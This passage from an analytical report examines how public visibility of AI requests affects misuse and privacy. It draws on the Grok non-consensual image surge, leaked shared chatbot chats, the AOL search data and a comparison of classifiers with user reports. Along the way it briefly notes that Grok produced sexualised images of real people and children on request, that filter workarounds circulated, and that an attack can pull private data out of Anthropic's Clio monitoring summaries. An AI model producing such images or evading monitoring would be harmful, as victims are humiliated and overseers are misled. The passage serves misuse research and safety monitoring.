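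The EU's case was also undecided in early December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but none of X's three reports had assessed Grok. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week.

### What each count measured

Outsiders began measuring the abuse almost at once, but their figures are easy to misread. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) collected 20,000 images that @Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting by subject. A vision model labelled the images, and a manual check of 100 of them gave similar proportions. In total, 53% of the images showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. AI Forensics found that this share had fallen below 10% by 13 and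 14 January.

Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort 525,000 images from the first week of January, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and counted sexualised images of men and children as well as women. It classed 65% of the sample as sexualised, which implies a total of about three million images.

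CCDH's widely quoted estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is extrapolated from 101 images in that sample. Sampling error alone could put it off by about 20% in either direction, and any mistakes in judging ages could add to that.

Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh examined 24 hours of @Grok's posts in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit, used a keyword search and found 1,625 abusive requests in one hour on 7 January. According to CIR's *Grok’d*, 72% of them concerned women, and 98% of those requests were sexualised.

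Fontana and colleagues collected the longest record, which starts after the restrictions. They used ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies from 19 February to 27 March 2026. Of the 50,041 image conversations their model could check, it flagged 2,643 as NSII, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 (3.05% of those checked). In 57 of the confirmed cases, the requester claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding these lowers the figure to 2.94%.

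| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec – 1 Jan | Images with anyone in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 |
| CCDH | 29 Dec – 8 Jan | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% of 20,000 |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 – 7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of 525,000 |
| Oh | 24 hours in early Jan | Suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
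| CIR | One hour on 7 Jan | Abusive requests found by keyword | 1,625 |
| AI Forensics | 13 – 14 Jan | Images with anyone in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb – 27 Mar | Explicit requests for NSII that Grok fulfilled | 2.94% to 3.05% of 50,041 |

The figures of 53% of images, under 10% and 3% can't be read as a single trend in abuse, because the first and last use different definitions. The 53% includes anyone in a bikini, even a user who asked for a beach picture of himself. The 3% includes only cases where the user explicitly asked for intimate imagery and Grok complied. Under that stricter definition, the December figure of 53% would have been lower, but by an unknown amount.

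The hourly counts vary for similar reasons. CCDH's total works out to about 11,000 sexualised images an hour, well above Oh's count and about seven times CIR's. Deepfake Watch cites a Reuters count of 102 attempts to undress women in ten minutes, or roughly 600 an hour. Keyword searches find only the wordings they include, and Reuters and CIR counted requests while Oh and CCDH counted images.

The two AI Forensics figures come closest to a fair comparison over time, because both measure minimal attire in @Grok's images. But they can't be used to tell whether users changed their behaviour, because if a filter refuses more requests, the share of such images falls even when just as many people ask for them.

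### Abuse in front of an audience

Many people made abusive requests even though others could see them, but public visibility may have deterred some people. Fontana and colleagues linked confirmed NSII to 839 of the 19,998 people in their sample who had asked for an image, so about 96% had no confirmed case. Without a similar group making requests in private, there is no way to tell whether that 96% would have behaved differently if their requests had been hidden.

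The choice of public Grok over private Grok is more informative. In the payoff model, somebody asks in public when the audience's reward plus the burden of switching exceeds the expected sanction. A private version was available inside the same app, so the burden was small for anyone who knew about it. People who asked in public anyway must have expected very little punishment, or gained something from being seen. (Replying under a photograph is also slightly easier than saving it and uploading it elsewhere, which may have been enough for some.)

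Making requests public may add to the attraction of misuse, because the victim sees the result. A man who wants to humiliate a woman can deliver an image to her and her followers by asking for it under her own picture. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok, at least a quarter of which were requests for images. About 95% of all the mentions were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post.

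CIR found signs of the same motive in requests about men, which were less often sexual and more often meant to make the target look ridiculous. Its analysts thought the repetition suggested that users were ganging up on people.

Public requests also gave other users something to copy. More than half of the requests that CIR collected shared similar or repeated wording. In one thread that Bouchaud describes, a teenager posted a picture of herself with an innocent request, and other users followed with a series of degrading and sexual requests, all of which Grok fulfilled. This fits the prediction that misuse spreads when people see others get away with it, although some of the repetition came from individuals who kept posting the same request.

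There is less evidence that users deliberately taught one another. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), a French news report, says that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly in June. Users may not have needed such guides in December. X and xAI told the Canadian office that "adversarial users" had evaded safeguards with innocuous-looking words, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked.

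The size of the audience is also uncertain. According to Conger and colleagues, X's head of product said on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, but he did not mention the images. Engagement across the whole site doesn't show how many people saw any particular picture.

Many requesters also revealed little about themselves. Bouchaud detected a face in only 30% of requesters' profile pictures and a first name in 27% of their usernames, and those faces and names may not have been genuine. So this was mostly a test of making requests visible under an account, which only sometimes identified the person behind it.

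Musk's threat of 3 January did not stop the abuse either, since Oh's count and CIR's both came after it. Requests might have been more frequent without the threat, but nobody has published figures for the hours before and after it that would show this. Musk had also posted his own bikini picture three days before the threat, so users had reason to doubt how seriously X would take the matter.

### The paywall as a test of identifiability

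The paywall looks like a natural experiment on the effect of tying requests to users' real names. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of @Grok's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. Verification on X usually comes with a paid subscription, which normally requires billing details. CIR argues that this makes abusers easier to trace and makes it harder for them to return after a ban, though X also accepts some payments in cryptocurrency.

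Abuse fell after 8 January, as we would expect if identifiability deters misuse. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images dropped significantly and that the share showing minimal attire fell from about half to under 10%. But the first filter arrived on the same day, and the craze may have been fading by then.

The paywall also had a much larger effect on who could make requests than on any one user's risk of being identified. Users who already subscribed were no easier to identify on 9 January than a week earlier. Most others lost access. Only people who subscribed to keep using the tool became easier to identify, and nobody knows how many did.

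Some arithmetic shows how much the change of users could explain. Suppose there was no filter and subscribers went on asking for exactly the same things. The number of images would fall by 78%, because the users who had made 78% of them were gone. For the share in minimal attire to fall from 53% to 10% as well, subscribers must already have been at 10% before the paywall, and everyone else at about 65%:

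*0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65% ≈ 53%*

Such a large gap between the two groups is possible but seems unlikely. The filter, a loss of interest or fear of punishment probably accounts for much of the change, and the filter is the simplest explanation. AI Forensics could test this by comparing verified and unverified users in its December sample, since both faced the same filters at the time.

Evidence from later in the year suggests that traceability has limits. All the NSII that Fontana and colleagues found dates from after the paywall, so X should have had payment details for most of the 839 requesters. Of these, 170 had more than one confirmed case, and together accounted for 56% of all confirmed cases. The nine most active requesters accounted for 309 cases (20.3%), or about 34 each in 37 days. These counts come from a sample, so the requesters' real totals were probably higher.

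X could identify these people from their payment details, but other users saw only the name on the account, which might not be their real name. The paywall therefore tested something closer to South Korea's identity checks than to Holz's claim about putting people's names on their pictures. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable figures from before the paywall, so they can't say whether NSII had become rarer, only that it continued.

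### Public Grok and private Grok

Users made much more explicit material on private Grok than on X, where most of the sexualised pictures showed people in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 private conversations and found nudity or sexual activity in the vast majority. It also found deepfakes of politicians and images of people who may have been minors.

People may have saved their worst requests for the private version, but the comparison can't establish this because the two versions differed in more than privacy. The website had offered an adult mode since August, could produce graphic videos, and had different filters. Someone who wanted explicit material had good reason to go there even if he didn't care who saw his requests.

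The sample is also unlikely to be typical. Outsiders can open a private Grok conversation only through a link the user has created, so the 2,000 conversations presumably came from people who had shared theirs. These users probably wanted some kind of audience, and they may be prouder of explicit material than users who keep everything to themselves.

The timing doesn't show displacement either. AI Forensics and Wired reported the explicit material on 7 January, a day before the paywall, so the users who made it had not gone to the website because of the paywall. Figures for private requests might settle the question, but xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes on its app and website.

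Still, users could easily have moved to Grok's website. CIR found in January that anyone could use it without logging in, paying or proving their age. A user who lost access to @Grok on 8 January could make the same picture there within minutes and post it on X himself, so the burden of switching in the payoff model was close to zero.

Accounts differ on how long people could use the website for this kind of abuse. xAI says it applied the same block to all versions on 14 January. But AI Forensics found that Grok could still make sexualised images of individuals on 20 January, and Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January that the restrictions did not cover the app or website. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website, including some of celebrities and an American politician, according to Clubic. Some may have been old images that nobody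 had removed.

The law may have encouraged xAI to concentrate its safety work on the public version of Grok. AI Forensics says that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's website and apps, and CIR describes a similar gap in Britain's Online Safety Act. A company in this position faces more legal risk from an image on X than from the same image in a private chat. xAI filtered the public account six days before the private versions. Making requests visible may therefore shift a company's safety work toward the public version, as well as shifting users' requests elsewhere.

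### Finding the abuse and getting it removed

The case for public visibility is much stronger for detection than for deterrence. Bouchaud collected his data on 2 January. AI Forensics published the results on 5 January, and Ofcom contacted X the same day. Within about three weeks, several organisations had made independent estimates without the company's help. There are no such estimates for private Grok, where adult content had been available for months.

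Although the requests were visible to every user, they were still hard for researchers to count. X declined a request for data that Fontana and colleagues made under the Digital Services Act in late 2025, before the surge. They then collected posts through accounts made for the purpose, which probably broke X's rules. CIR relied on keywords because of limits on X's data service.

Public posts also helped somewhat to identify repeat offenders. CIR found location information for 16 of the 20 most prolific accounts, but usually only a country. Police could use this to work out which laws might apply, but not whom to arrest. Six of the 20 accounts were created in 2025, and several were older. The owners of the older accounts presumably had something to lose by misusing them, but this did not deter them.

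Detection matters to a victim mainly if it gets the picture taken down. On 2 January, days after @Grok's apology, Bouchaud found most of the images still online. An earlier audit of X's reporting channels, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei and colleagues, 2024), suggests that reporting the images might have achieved little. According to Fontana and colleagues, over three weeks X removed none of the images that the auditors reported as non-consensual nudity, but it promptly removed images they reported for copyright infringement.

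X could therefore remove pictures quickly when it chose to, but a public post with a working "report" button did not guarantee that anyone would act. The audit took place before @Grok could make images, and X may have improved since. X told the Canadian office that by 6 March 2026 it had removed 126 posts containing child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. That count excludes posts X found in its own searches, and there is no figure for how many reports it received, so the count could reflect poor enforcement or few complaints.

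X also said that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada was not satisfied, because X did not say what number it had halved. The office also objected that the companies took more than ten days to introduce technical restrictions after starting their crisis procedure on 28 December. Grok had posted millions of images by the time the restrictions were introduced.

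### Would punishment have made the difference?

A defender of public requests could say that X never fairly tested visibility, because people recognised the abuse within days but the users responsible rarely faced consequences. On this view, Grok shows the result of publishing requests without enforcing the company's rules.

According to documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. In its privacy assessment, xAI had counted on accounts to discourage abuse, reasoning that limiting use without a login would tie bad actors to accounts it could then ban. This plan depends on the company actually banning people. The assessment rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

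A rough calculation from Fontana and colleagues' figures suggests that consistent bans might have prevented 45% of the cases. The 170 repeat requesters accounted for 857 of the 1,526 cases. If X had suspended each of them after their first case, and none had returned, 687 cases would not have happened, even if the bans had deterred no newcomers. The other 55% were first cases, which bans could prevent only by making people afraid to try.

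But X told the Canadian office that it had suspended users for repeated or egregious violations and reported some of them to the police. X gave no details showing how likely a suspension was, so users may have known about the risk and accepted it.

Informal punishment was also weak. Victims objected publicly and the outcry was worldwide, but governments investigated X and xAI. CIR also saw users blame women for posting ordinary photographs of themselves, and an audience that argues about whether the victim is at fault can't be relied on to shame the man who made the picture.

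The bigger problem with this defence is that a company can ban people without publishing their requests, so any abuse that bans alone would have stopped is not a reason to publish. Publishing requests would help only if onlookers caught abuse that the company had missed, or if their pressure made it act. Pressure probably did make X act in January, when outsiders could count the images and X restricted the tool within days of the first reports.

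Such pressure can take a long time to lead to a penalty. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada used the case to call for the power to impose fines and issue orders. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue but had not fined it by mid-October. SpaceX, which became xAI's parent company in February, estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in a stock-market filing, according to Clubic. These costs could push a company to enforce its rules, but a user deciding whether to reply to a stranger's photograph is unlikely to think about them.

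Even if X bans a user quickly, the picture is already public, so the ban may protect other women but not the one pictured. To find out whether bans also discourage other users, researchers would need X's records of when it suspended each account and what people who had seen that account's requests did next.

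## What exposure costs lawful users

Outsiders could count the abuse on X only by collecting large numbers of requests to Grok, many of them harmless. A request to brighten a holiday photograph reveals very little about the user, but a conversation with a chatbot can reveal an illness, a debt or an affair. In 2025 many people published such conversations, often without meaning to.

### Meta AI's Discover feed

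When Meta launched Discover in April 2025, it presented the feed as a source of ideas, suggesting that users could "recycle a clever prompt or remix it". About a week later, Fast Company Middle East's *Meta’s AI social feed is a privacy disaster waiting to happen* compared chatbots to a confession booth and warned that anyone scrolling through the feed might soon read questions about rashes and unhappy marriages.

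By June, people were finding posts like these. Gizmodo reported that in an hour of browsing the feed, the technology investor Justine Moore saw tax and medical records, home addresses, confessions of affairs and draft apologies for crimes. Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* describes a user who asked whether a relative could be liable for an employer's unpaid taxes. Another user had added "keep this private" to posts that were already public. *‘Incredibly Concerning’* (Ticong, 2025) lists requests for help with a letter ending a tenancy, a school's warning notice and a statement for a court.

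Posts were usually easy to trace to their writers because people logged in with their Facebook or Instagram accounts. In 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats*, the reporter could connect almost all of the personal chats to real people.

These observers were looking for embarrassing posts, and nobody has published figures for how many posts were personal or accidental. But a user who writes "keep this private" on a public post has clearly misunderstood the app.

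Meta replied that posting a chat took several steps, which it had designed to slow people down. CPO Magazine's *Meta AI Adds Warning That All Prompts, Including Those With Personal Information* instead reports that the app collected prompts for the feed unless users opted out. Most other reports agree with Meta that users had to press a button. The dispute is over what they thought the button did, and extra steps do little for users who misunderstand that. Some seemed to believe that "Share" saved a chat privately, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025). Rachel Tobac, a security expert, pointed out that people don't expect a chatbot to have a social feed.

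In mid-June, Meta added a warning that posted prompts were "public and visible to everyone" and might appear in its other apps. Engadget found that the warning seemed to appear only the first time someone shared a chat. More than 10,000 people signed the Mozilla Foundation's petition for clearer design, *Meta* (2025). According to the petition, Meta also introduced a mandatory warning screen but kept it only briefly. The petition asked Meta to notify people who had already posted, because a new warning would not help them.

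Around the same time, the feed started showing fewer text conversations and more AI-made pictures and videos. Vibes, which replaced Discover that September, shows only videos. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) describes posting to the feed and sending a video to friends as separate choices, so users may find it easier to tell who will see what they share.

The move away from text suggests that publishing image requests harms users less than publishing chats. One Discover user asked for an "egg with one eye made of black and gold", a request that reveals almost nothing about them. Midjourney's members may therefore be comfortable with public requests for reasons that don't apply to a general chatbot.

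### Shared links in search results

Someone who shares a link to a chat usually has a particular reader in mind, such as a friend or colleague. In 2025, search engines made many of these chats available to everyone.

ChatGPT users who created a link to share a conversation could also tick a box that let search engines find it. According to Search Engine Land, OpenAI wanted to help people discover useful conversations. Fortune (2025) reports that the option came with a disclaimer, but that Google indexed more than 4,500 conversations. They included mental health disclosures, confessions of crime and a company's private software code, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare*. The chats did not show users' names, but Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google* notes that some contained details that could point to a particular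 person.

OpenAI removed the option on 31 July. Its security chief said the option gave people too many opportunities to "accidentally share things they didn't intend to" (quoted in Willison, *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, 2025).

Unlike ChatGPT, Grok had no tick box for allowing search engines to index shared chats. When users pressed "Share" to create a link, search engines could index the conversation without the users' knowledge, according to Cyber Daily's *370k Grok AI chats leaked after being indexed on Google* (2025). By August 2025, Google had indexed about 370,000 Grok chats, including medical questions and at least one password. The number found for ChatGPT was much smaller, but the tick box may not be the reason, because reporters counted only the chats they could find and neither company said how many links its users had created.

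The same thing happened to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in July 2026. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports that people found at least 200 conversations through search engines, some with names and contact details. *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (Horne, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had not given search engines a list of shared chats, so the links had probably spread because users posted them publicly. Claude told users that "anyone with the link" could read a chat, but did not clearly warn them that a search engine might list it. Anthropic had the links removed from search results, but by then people had saved and circulated many of the conversations.

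These incidents show what people ask when they expect privacy. They can't show a chilling effect, because people who don't know they have an audience have no reason to hold back. A service that warned everyone clearly and in advance would expose fewer secrets, but more questions might go unasked. **A good warning reduces accidental exposure, but may increase the chilling effect.**

### Requests without names

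A service could publish requests without their authors' names. In August 2006, the internet company AOL did this with about 20 million searches by some 657,000 people, which it released for research. It replaced each username with a number. Within days, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of The New York Times had identified user 4417749. They could do so because the searches contained several clues:

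1. The number tied together hundreds of searches that one person had made over three months.
2. Some were local, such as one for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and one for homes sold in a nearby subdivision.
3. Others were for several people with the surname Arnold, who were probably relatives.
4. Lilburn had about 11,000 residents, and roughly one American in 2,000 is called Arnold, so one would expect only five or six Arnolds in the town.
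5. The reporters contacted Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers.

It took several searches together to identify her, which was possible mainly because the same number linked them. A permanent pseudonym would link a user's requests in the same way. Even without one, a single long chat may contain enough clues to identify the user.

Arnold's searches could also have misled anyone who read them. She had looked up hand tremors, bipolar disorder and the effects of nicotine, so a reader might have concluded that she was a smoker in poor health. But she told the reporters that she often researched her friends' medical problems, and that one friend needed to quit smoking.

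Mistakes like this matter more when a search looks dangerous. Another user in the AOL file had searched for ways to kill a wife. That user could have been a murderer, a novelist or someone who likes crime stories, and nobody can tell which from the search alone.

Suppose that ten of AOL's 657,000 users were planning violence and all ten made an alarming search, while one in every thousand of the others made one for an innocent reason. Onlookers would find 667 users who had made alarming searches, and only 1.5% of them would be planning violence. If the onlookers published all 667 names, they would accuse 657 innocent people.

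False accusations are probably less likely with NSII, because asking for a fake nude of a colleague is itself misuse, while asking about poison is at most a clue to some other wrongdoing. Letting strangers look for misuse is therefore easier to defend on an image service than on a chatbot.

AOL soon withdrew the file and apologised, but copies had already spread.

Chats can contain even more personal information than searches, because people paste whole documents into them. In *Trust No Bot*, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found identifying information in 48% of the translation requests and 16% of the code-editing requests in WildChat, although neither task sounds particularly personal. They also warned that software for detecting names and addresses misses sensitive subjects such as sexual preferences and drug use.

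Private chats may contain even more personal detail than WildChat's, because its consent notice probably put off the most cautious people. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that ShareGPT's collection of shared chats was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other identifying details.

### People named in someone else's request

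Many of the people in these records never used the chatbot. The indexed ChatGPT conversations included companies' internal evaluations of job applicants. CPO Magazine reports that a Discover user shared material for a court case that named the people involved, and that some recordings on Discover seemed to contain children's voices. The Claude chats included what looked like transcripts of private exchanges.

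Users may reveal other people's details without thinking. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) points out that people upload long emails and contracts for a chatbot to summarise or search. Someone who wants a two-line summary of an email has little reason to remove the sender's name first. This may also be why Mireshghallah and colleagues found so much identifying information in translation requests.

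A better warning doesn't protect people mentioned in a request, because only the person typing sees it. If a manager ignores the warning and types in details about a job applicant, the applicant loses her privacy without having had a choice. She may not know the conversation exists, in which case she can't ask anyone to delete it.

Meta now tells users of Vibes and its AI app that they can delete pictures and videos that include them, which gives some control to people who appear in other users' media. But a person has to know about a video to remove it, and a text that mentions "my sister in Leeds" is much harder for the sister to find, even though her friends might recognise her from it.

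### Writing for an audience

The best evidence of how chatbot users behave when they know somebody may be reading comes from Song and colleagues' study of shared accounts. The 245 people in their survey were between 18 and 64 years old, and three-quarters of them mainly used ChatGPT. When the researchers asked about the rules for sharing an account, 63% of the rules that people mentioned concerned privacy. (The figure refers to 57 of 91 statements, not to 63% of the people.)

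Some interviewees described censoring themselves before they wrote anything. One used more formal and polite language because co-users could see every word. Another wanted the chatbot to tell their fortune from a birthdate, but decided not to ask after thinking about who might read it. This small chilling effect involved a question that hardly anyone would call shameful.

Others asked their questions but hid them by deleting or editing chats, or by using a temporary mode that kept no history. One woman deleted everything because some co-users might think she did nothing but work and others that she didn't know enough. She also kept a free personal account for private matters.

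Several people had opened separate accounts like this and asked their questions privately instead of giving them up, as the payoff model predicts when switching is easy.

The interviewees had some reason to be careful. One man asked the chatbot to confirm that his girlfriend was at fault in an argument, and she challenged him after reading the request. A mother read her son's account of his feelings after a scolding and wished she hadn't. Another interviewee's colleagues joked about somebody's request for a fortune-telling session.

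Audience reward took a harmless form in some people, who wrote for their audience instead of hiding from it. One improved the English in requests for conversation practice because co-users might see them. Another said that part of them wanted to be read, in case it had a good influence on others.

These interviews show several ways people react to an audience, but not how common each is. Song and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts, social media and Korean university forums, and describe the sample as exploratory, not representative. Participants reported their own behaviour, which may differ from what they did. The researchers did not measure misuse, so the study can't show whether co-users' presence stopped anyone from making a harmful request.

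The study could also understate the chilling effect, because everyone in it had agreed to share an account, and people who would hate having their chats read had probably refused. But most participants shared with people they knew, and an audience of strangers might bother them less.

Earlier research supports the idea that the type of audience matters. Song and colleagues cite a study of chatbots in public places, where people joked or showed off when friends were nearby, stayed formal in front of strangers and were more direct when alone. They also cite studies of Facebook and Twitter users who wrote posts but decided not to publish them after considering who might see them.

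### What users say they want

Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than email or social media posts, and doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances, and 13% had asked for legal guidance.

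People may consider their chats sensitive because they have discussed their health in them, and they may have decided that getting an answer was worth the risk. This could explain what the researchers see as a stark disconnect between people's worries and their behaviour. If the company made those chats public, the risk would rise, and some people would probably stop asking.

In an experiment within the survey, each person read 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how worrying each one was. The researchers randomly varied seven features, including who received the chats, for what purpose, and whether the user had consented. Only informed consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details made a detectable difference. Ratings did not differ detectably between scenarios where the recipient was a hospital and those where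 it was a technology company.

This supports asking for permission and hiding names, but it doesn't show how people feel about a public feed, because the recipients were organisations or researchers, not friends, employers or the general public. People may also have overestimated how well anonymity protects them, since they were rating a promise and had not seen how reporters identified Thelma Arnold.

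People in the survey also said they would not give a chatbot access to their emails, search history or devices, even for a premium subscription worth $200. Midjourney's members accept a milder version of this trade, since they pay less if they let others see their work. The two findings are compatible, because pictures usually reveal less than emails and people often give up more privacy in practice than they say they would.

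### Who has the most to lose

The harm from a bad reaction (s in the payoff model) varies widely between lawful users, even when their requests look alike. Someone who asks about HIV medication could lose a relationship or a job if other people read the question, while someone who asks about hay fever tablets would lose nothing.

A woman planning to leave a violent partner is most at risk from readers who know her. Hiding her name may not protect her, because her partner could recognise her from the ages of her children or the details of an argument. Research that Song and colleagues cite describes survivors of abuse who created secret email and social media accounts to stay in touch with people who supported them. One turned off her phone's location tracking because her ex-husband had logged in to her Google account. Another study, of women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh who shared phones,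 found that they locked apps, deleted their records or avoided using the phone in front of others.

Public requests expose dissidents to their governments, which can copy the feed without a warrant or the company's help and search the copy years later, after the law has changed. No known study has measured how dissidents react to public AI requests, but Google searches and Wikipedia reading on sensitive topics fell after the 2013 Snowden leaks, which suggests that even people in democracies hold back when they think the state is watching.

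Privacy may also depend on money and technical skill. A public default can expose lawful users who can't afford a private mode or don't understand the settings, while a determined abuser with a good computer avoids it.

A company can easily miss these harms in its records. A person who fears exposure may never open an account, or may leave after reading the first warning, so she doesn't appear in any count of complaints. If the company surveyed only its remaining users, it could conclude that hardly anyone minds.

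### What users gain from seeing others' requests

Visible requests also help people learn. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees used to tell the chatbot only to "shorten the text", but started specifying how much to cut after seeing a co-user ask for exactly 1,000 characters. Another saw a mathematician introduce himself to the chatbot at the start of a request, and began doing the same to get more relevant answers. A third hoped that everyone on the account would benefit from reading one another's questions, and reused some of the other users' requests with small changes.

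These benefits are real but modest, and they come from small groups rather than a public service with millions of users. They also don't require every request to be public. If a thousand people chose to publish good examples, everyone else could learn from them, and someone asking about HIV medication could still keep the question private.

However, voluntary sharing might leave out some of the most useful examples. People tend to publish requests they consider clever or entertaining, and are unlikely to publish "make this 1,000 characters". The interviewee learned from that request only because the co-user had not hidden it.

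## Partial visibility as a way to monitor misuse

A service could show requests to people outside the company in a limited form, for example without names, after a delay or only to chosen reviewers. This partial visibility is an alternative to publishing every request or only those that users volunteer. The case for it rests more on detection than on deterrence, so the strength of that case depends on how much misuse outsiders would catch that the company's own monitoring misses.

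### Counting correct and false reports

A visible request leads to action only if somebody sees it, recognises it as misuse and reports it, and the provider then acts on the report. Precision and recall, the measures that the DiffusionDB researchers reported for their classifier, describe how well people or software manage everything before the last step:

*precision = correct flags ÷ all flags*

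*recall = correct flags ÷ all harmful requests*

Low precision wastes reviewers' time and puts innocent users under suspicion. Low recall leaves misuse undetected.

A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 3% (30,000) are harmful. Other users see 10% of all requests, and they report 5% of the harmful ones they see and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The company also runs every request through an automated classifier, which flags 98% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones.

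| | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other users | 150 | 97 | 61% | 0.5% |
| Classifier | 29,400 | 19,400 | 60% | 98% |

User reports and the classifier have almost the same precision because users are 50 times as likely to report a harmful request as a harmless one (5% against 0.1%), and the classifier is 49 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one (98% against 2%). The classifier finds 196 times as much misuse, but its flags take far more work to review. At five minutes each, its 48,800 flags would occupy about 25 people full time, while one person could check the users' 247 reports in three days.

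The numbers are invented, so it helps to see which of them matter.

| Change to the example | Users: precision, recall | Classifier: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61%, 0.5% | 60%, 98% |
| Only 0.1% of requests are harmful | 5%, 0.5% | 5%, 98% |
| Users wrongly report 0.5% of harmless requests | 24%, 0.5% | 60%, 98% |
| The classifier's false-alarm rate is 0.5% | 61%, 0.5% | 86%, 98% |
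| Twenty users see every request | 50%, 64% | 60%, 98% |

Rarer misuse lowers the precision of the classifier and of user reports equally, and small changes in their false-alarm rates determine which is more precise. User reports approach the classifier's recall only with a much larger audience. If each of 20 viewers has a 5% chance of reporting a harmful request, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Showing each request to 20 people would take 20 million viewings a month. The calculation also assumes that viewers decide independently, but in practice each may think that someone else has already reported the request.

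The classifier that Fontana and colleagues used on public Grok conversations had a recall of about 98% in a validation test, but that figure may be too high for the full collection. Its precision was 58% when a person checked everything it had flagged. The test set contained 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations, while in the full collection the unflagged ones outnumbered the flagged by 18 to 1. The published scores fit a single miss among the 100 unflagged conversations. If 1% of all 47,398 unflagged conversations were misses, the classifier overlooked about 474 cases and its recall was 76%. The true figure could be well above or below that, because one miss is too few for a firm estimate.

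Some classification errors reflect disagreement among the three researchers who labelled the test conversations. They sometimes differed over whether a picture showed a real person or whether it was intimate, and in those cases no classifier could agree with all three.

### What people notice that software misses

People can contribute knowledge that isn't in the request. For example, the woman in a photograph knows whether she agreed to an edit, but a classifier or moderator can't tell. She may also recognise the requester's account name as a former boyfriend's when nobody else would.

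Context also helps people spot misuse, though software can use some of it too. In 28% of the NSII cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, the user asked Grok to put a specific costume on somebody, usually by supplying a picture of the person and another of the outfit. Each picture may be unobjectionable on its own.

Outsiders may be most useful for finding new kinds of abuse. On 9 January 2026, analysts at CIR took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material with Grok, and a third method for keeping adult images from being deleted. They reported all three to X. CIR argued that X's own staff could have found them just as easily, but evidently nobody had blocked them.

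Suppose that 3,000 of the 30,000 harmful requests in the example use a new disguise that the classifier misses completely, and that other users report only 15 of them. If those reports help the company retrain the classifier to catch 80% of such requests, it will stop 2,400 a month. A few good reports can therefore stop many more harmful requests than they flag, provided that somebody at the company notices the 15 unusual reports among 247.

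### How providers monitor private requests

Outsiders who review visible requests would add to the monitoring that OpenAI already does. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company checks ChatGPT conversations. Classifiers, blocklists and other software flag conversations with warning signs, and trained staff read them in context. Staff can dismiss a flag, ban the user or escalate the case, and they notify the police if they find an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company also accepts reports from users and outsiders, so it can receive tips without publishing anyone's requests.

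Checks on single conversations can miss accounts that work together, so Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find them. *CLIOPATRA*, a paper on attacking Clio, explains how the tool works. First, a model describes each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then clusters similar descriptions and drops clusters with few users or conversations, for example under 50. Finally, another model grades each cluster's summary from 1 to 5 for privacy.

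Anthropic's *Clio* paper describes using the tool to find coordinated misuse, watch for unexpected problems around product launches and major world events, and check where existing classifiers flag too much or too little. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* reports that Clio exposed a network of spammers whose individual queries did not necessarily break any rule. A stranger scrolling through a public feed would probably have overlooked those queries.

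A company that showed Clio's summaries to outsiders would face two difficulties. Dropping small groups of chats protects privacy but may also hide, for example, a man who makes fake nudes of one colleague. And *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from such summaries, so removing names and grouping chats does not guarantee anonymity.

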